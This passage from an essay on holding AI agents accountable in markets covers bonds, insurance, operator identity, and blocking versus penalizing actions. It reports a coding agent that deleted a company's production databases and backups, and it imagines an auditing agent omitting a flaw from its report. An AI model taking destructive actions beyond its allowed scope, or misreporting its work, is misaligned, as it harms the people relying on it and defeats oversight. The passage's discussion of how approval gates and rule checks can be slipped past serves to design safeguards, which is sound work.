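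The chain doesn't stop a principal who is willing to lose money. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that such a principal could keep an agent misbehaving until someone detects it, and their planned experiment doesn't test this case. At the default settings, their treasury, which pays for the insurance fund among other things, would spend $98,700 a month and take in about $51,000 until its managers changed the rates.

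A larger objection is that open markets don't require such a chain. Anyone can register an agent under ERC-8004 without giving a legal name, so an operator that wants to avoid responsibility can use an open market instead of AgentCity. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the law allow only agents tied to a recognized person or company to transact. Countries would have to enforce this against foreign markets, and an operator could still register an agent to a company with no assets. Identifying the operator is most useful when the operator must also carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets.

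### Penalizing an act or making it impossible

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS Software, along with their backups, in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. The agent used an access token with too many permissions. A stake could have paid for some of the damage, but a token that didn't allow deletion would have prevented it.

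Bindschaedler and colleagues sort an agent's actions by what can be done after a mistake:

- Software can undo a reversible action, such as a change to a file with saved versions, so no payout is needed.
- A compensable action causes limited damage that someone can measure and pay for, such as deleting too many database records when a recent backup exists.
- Data leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects are excluded from the system, because nobody can reliably limit or measure the harm in advance. These actions need approval beforehand.

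Before allowing an action that could require compensation, the system checks that the bond covers all open claims plus the largest payout the action could require. After a mistake, it first tries to repair the damage and then pays for what remains. In tests on a database, this cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did equally well, so the improvement came from the bond and the rule rather than from the blockchain.

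Prevention requires a program or a person to recognize the forbidden act before it happens. AgentCity automatically rejects a proposed set of tasks that exceeds its budget or breaks other formal rules, which Ruan and Zhang say makes violations "impossible, not merely punishable". A harmful plan that satisfies every formal rule would still pass. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* goes further and admits only tasks whose limits and results a machine can verify, which excludes open-ended research and most creative work.

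Blocking also has costs. An email assistant that needs approval for every message saves its user little time, and a user who approves hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them. It makes sense to require approval for irreversible actions and to let agents take reversible ones freely. Most jobs need a mixture of prevention and penalties:

| Job | What a market or client can block | What it can only penalize |
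|---|---|---|
| Paying bills and buying goods | Payments to unapproved recipients or above a limit | Bad purchases within the limit |
| Maintaining databases | Deletion without approval and a separate backup | Careless changes that need repair |
| Handling personal data | Access to unnecessary records and outside connections | Misuse of records the job requires |
| Writing software | Changes to live systems before tests and review | Hidden weaknesses that pass review |
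| Auditing a smart contract | Large, fast withdrawals from the contract | Leaving a flaw out of the report |

Blocking stopped crime in the simulated town, but it can't stop an auditor from leaving a flaw out of its report, so the client has to limit the money in the contract. The client can start with $100,000 and add more as further reviews find nothing, which keeps the value of a hidden flaw low in the early months. An auditor willing to wait could still profit later, which is a reason to hire a different auditor before each large increase.
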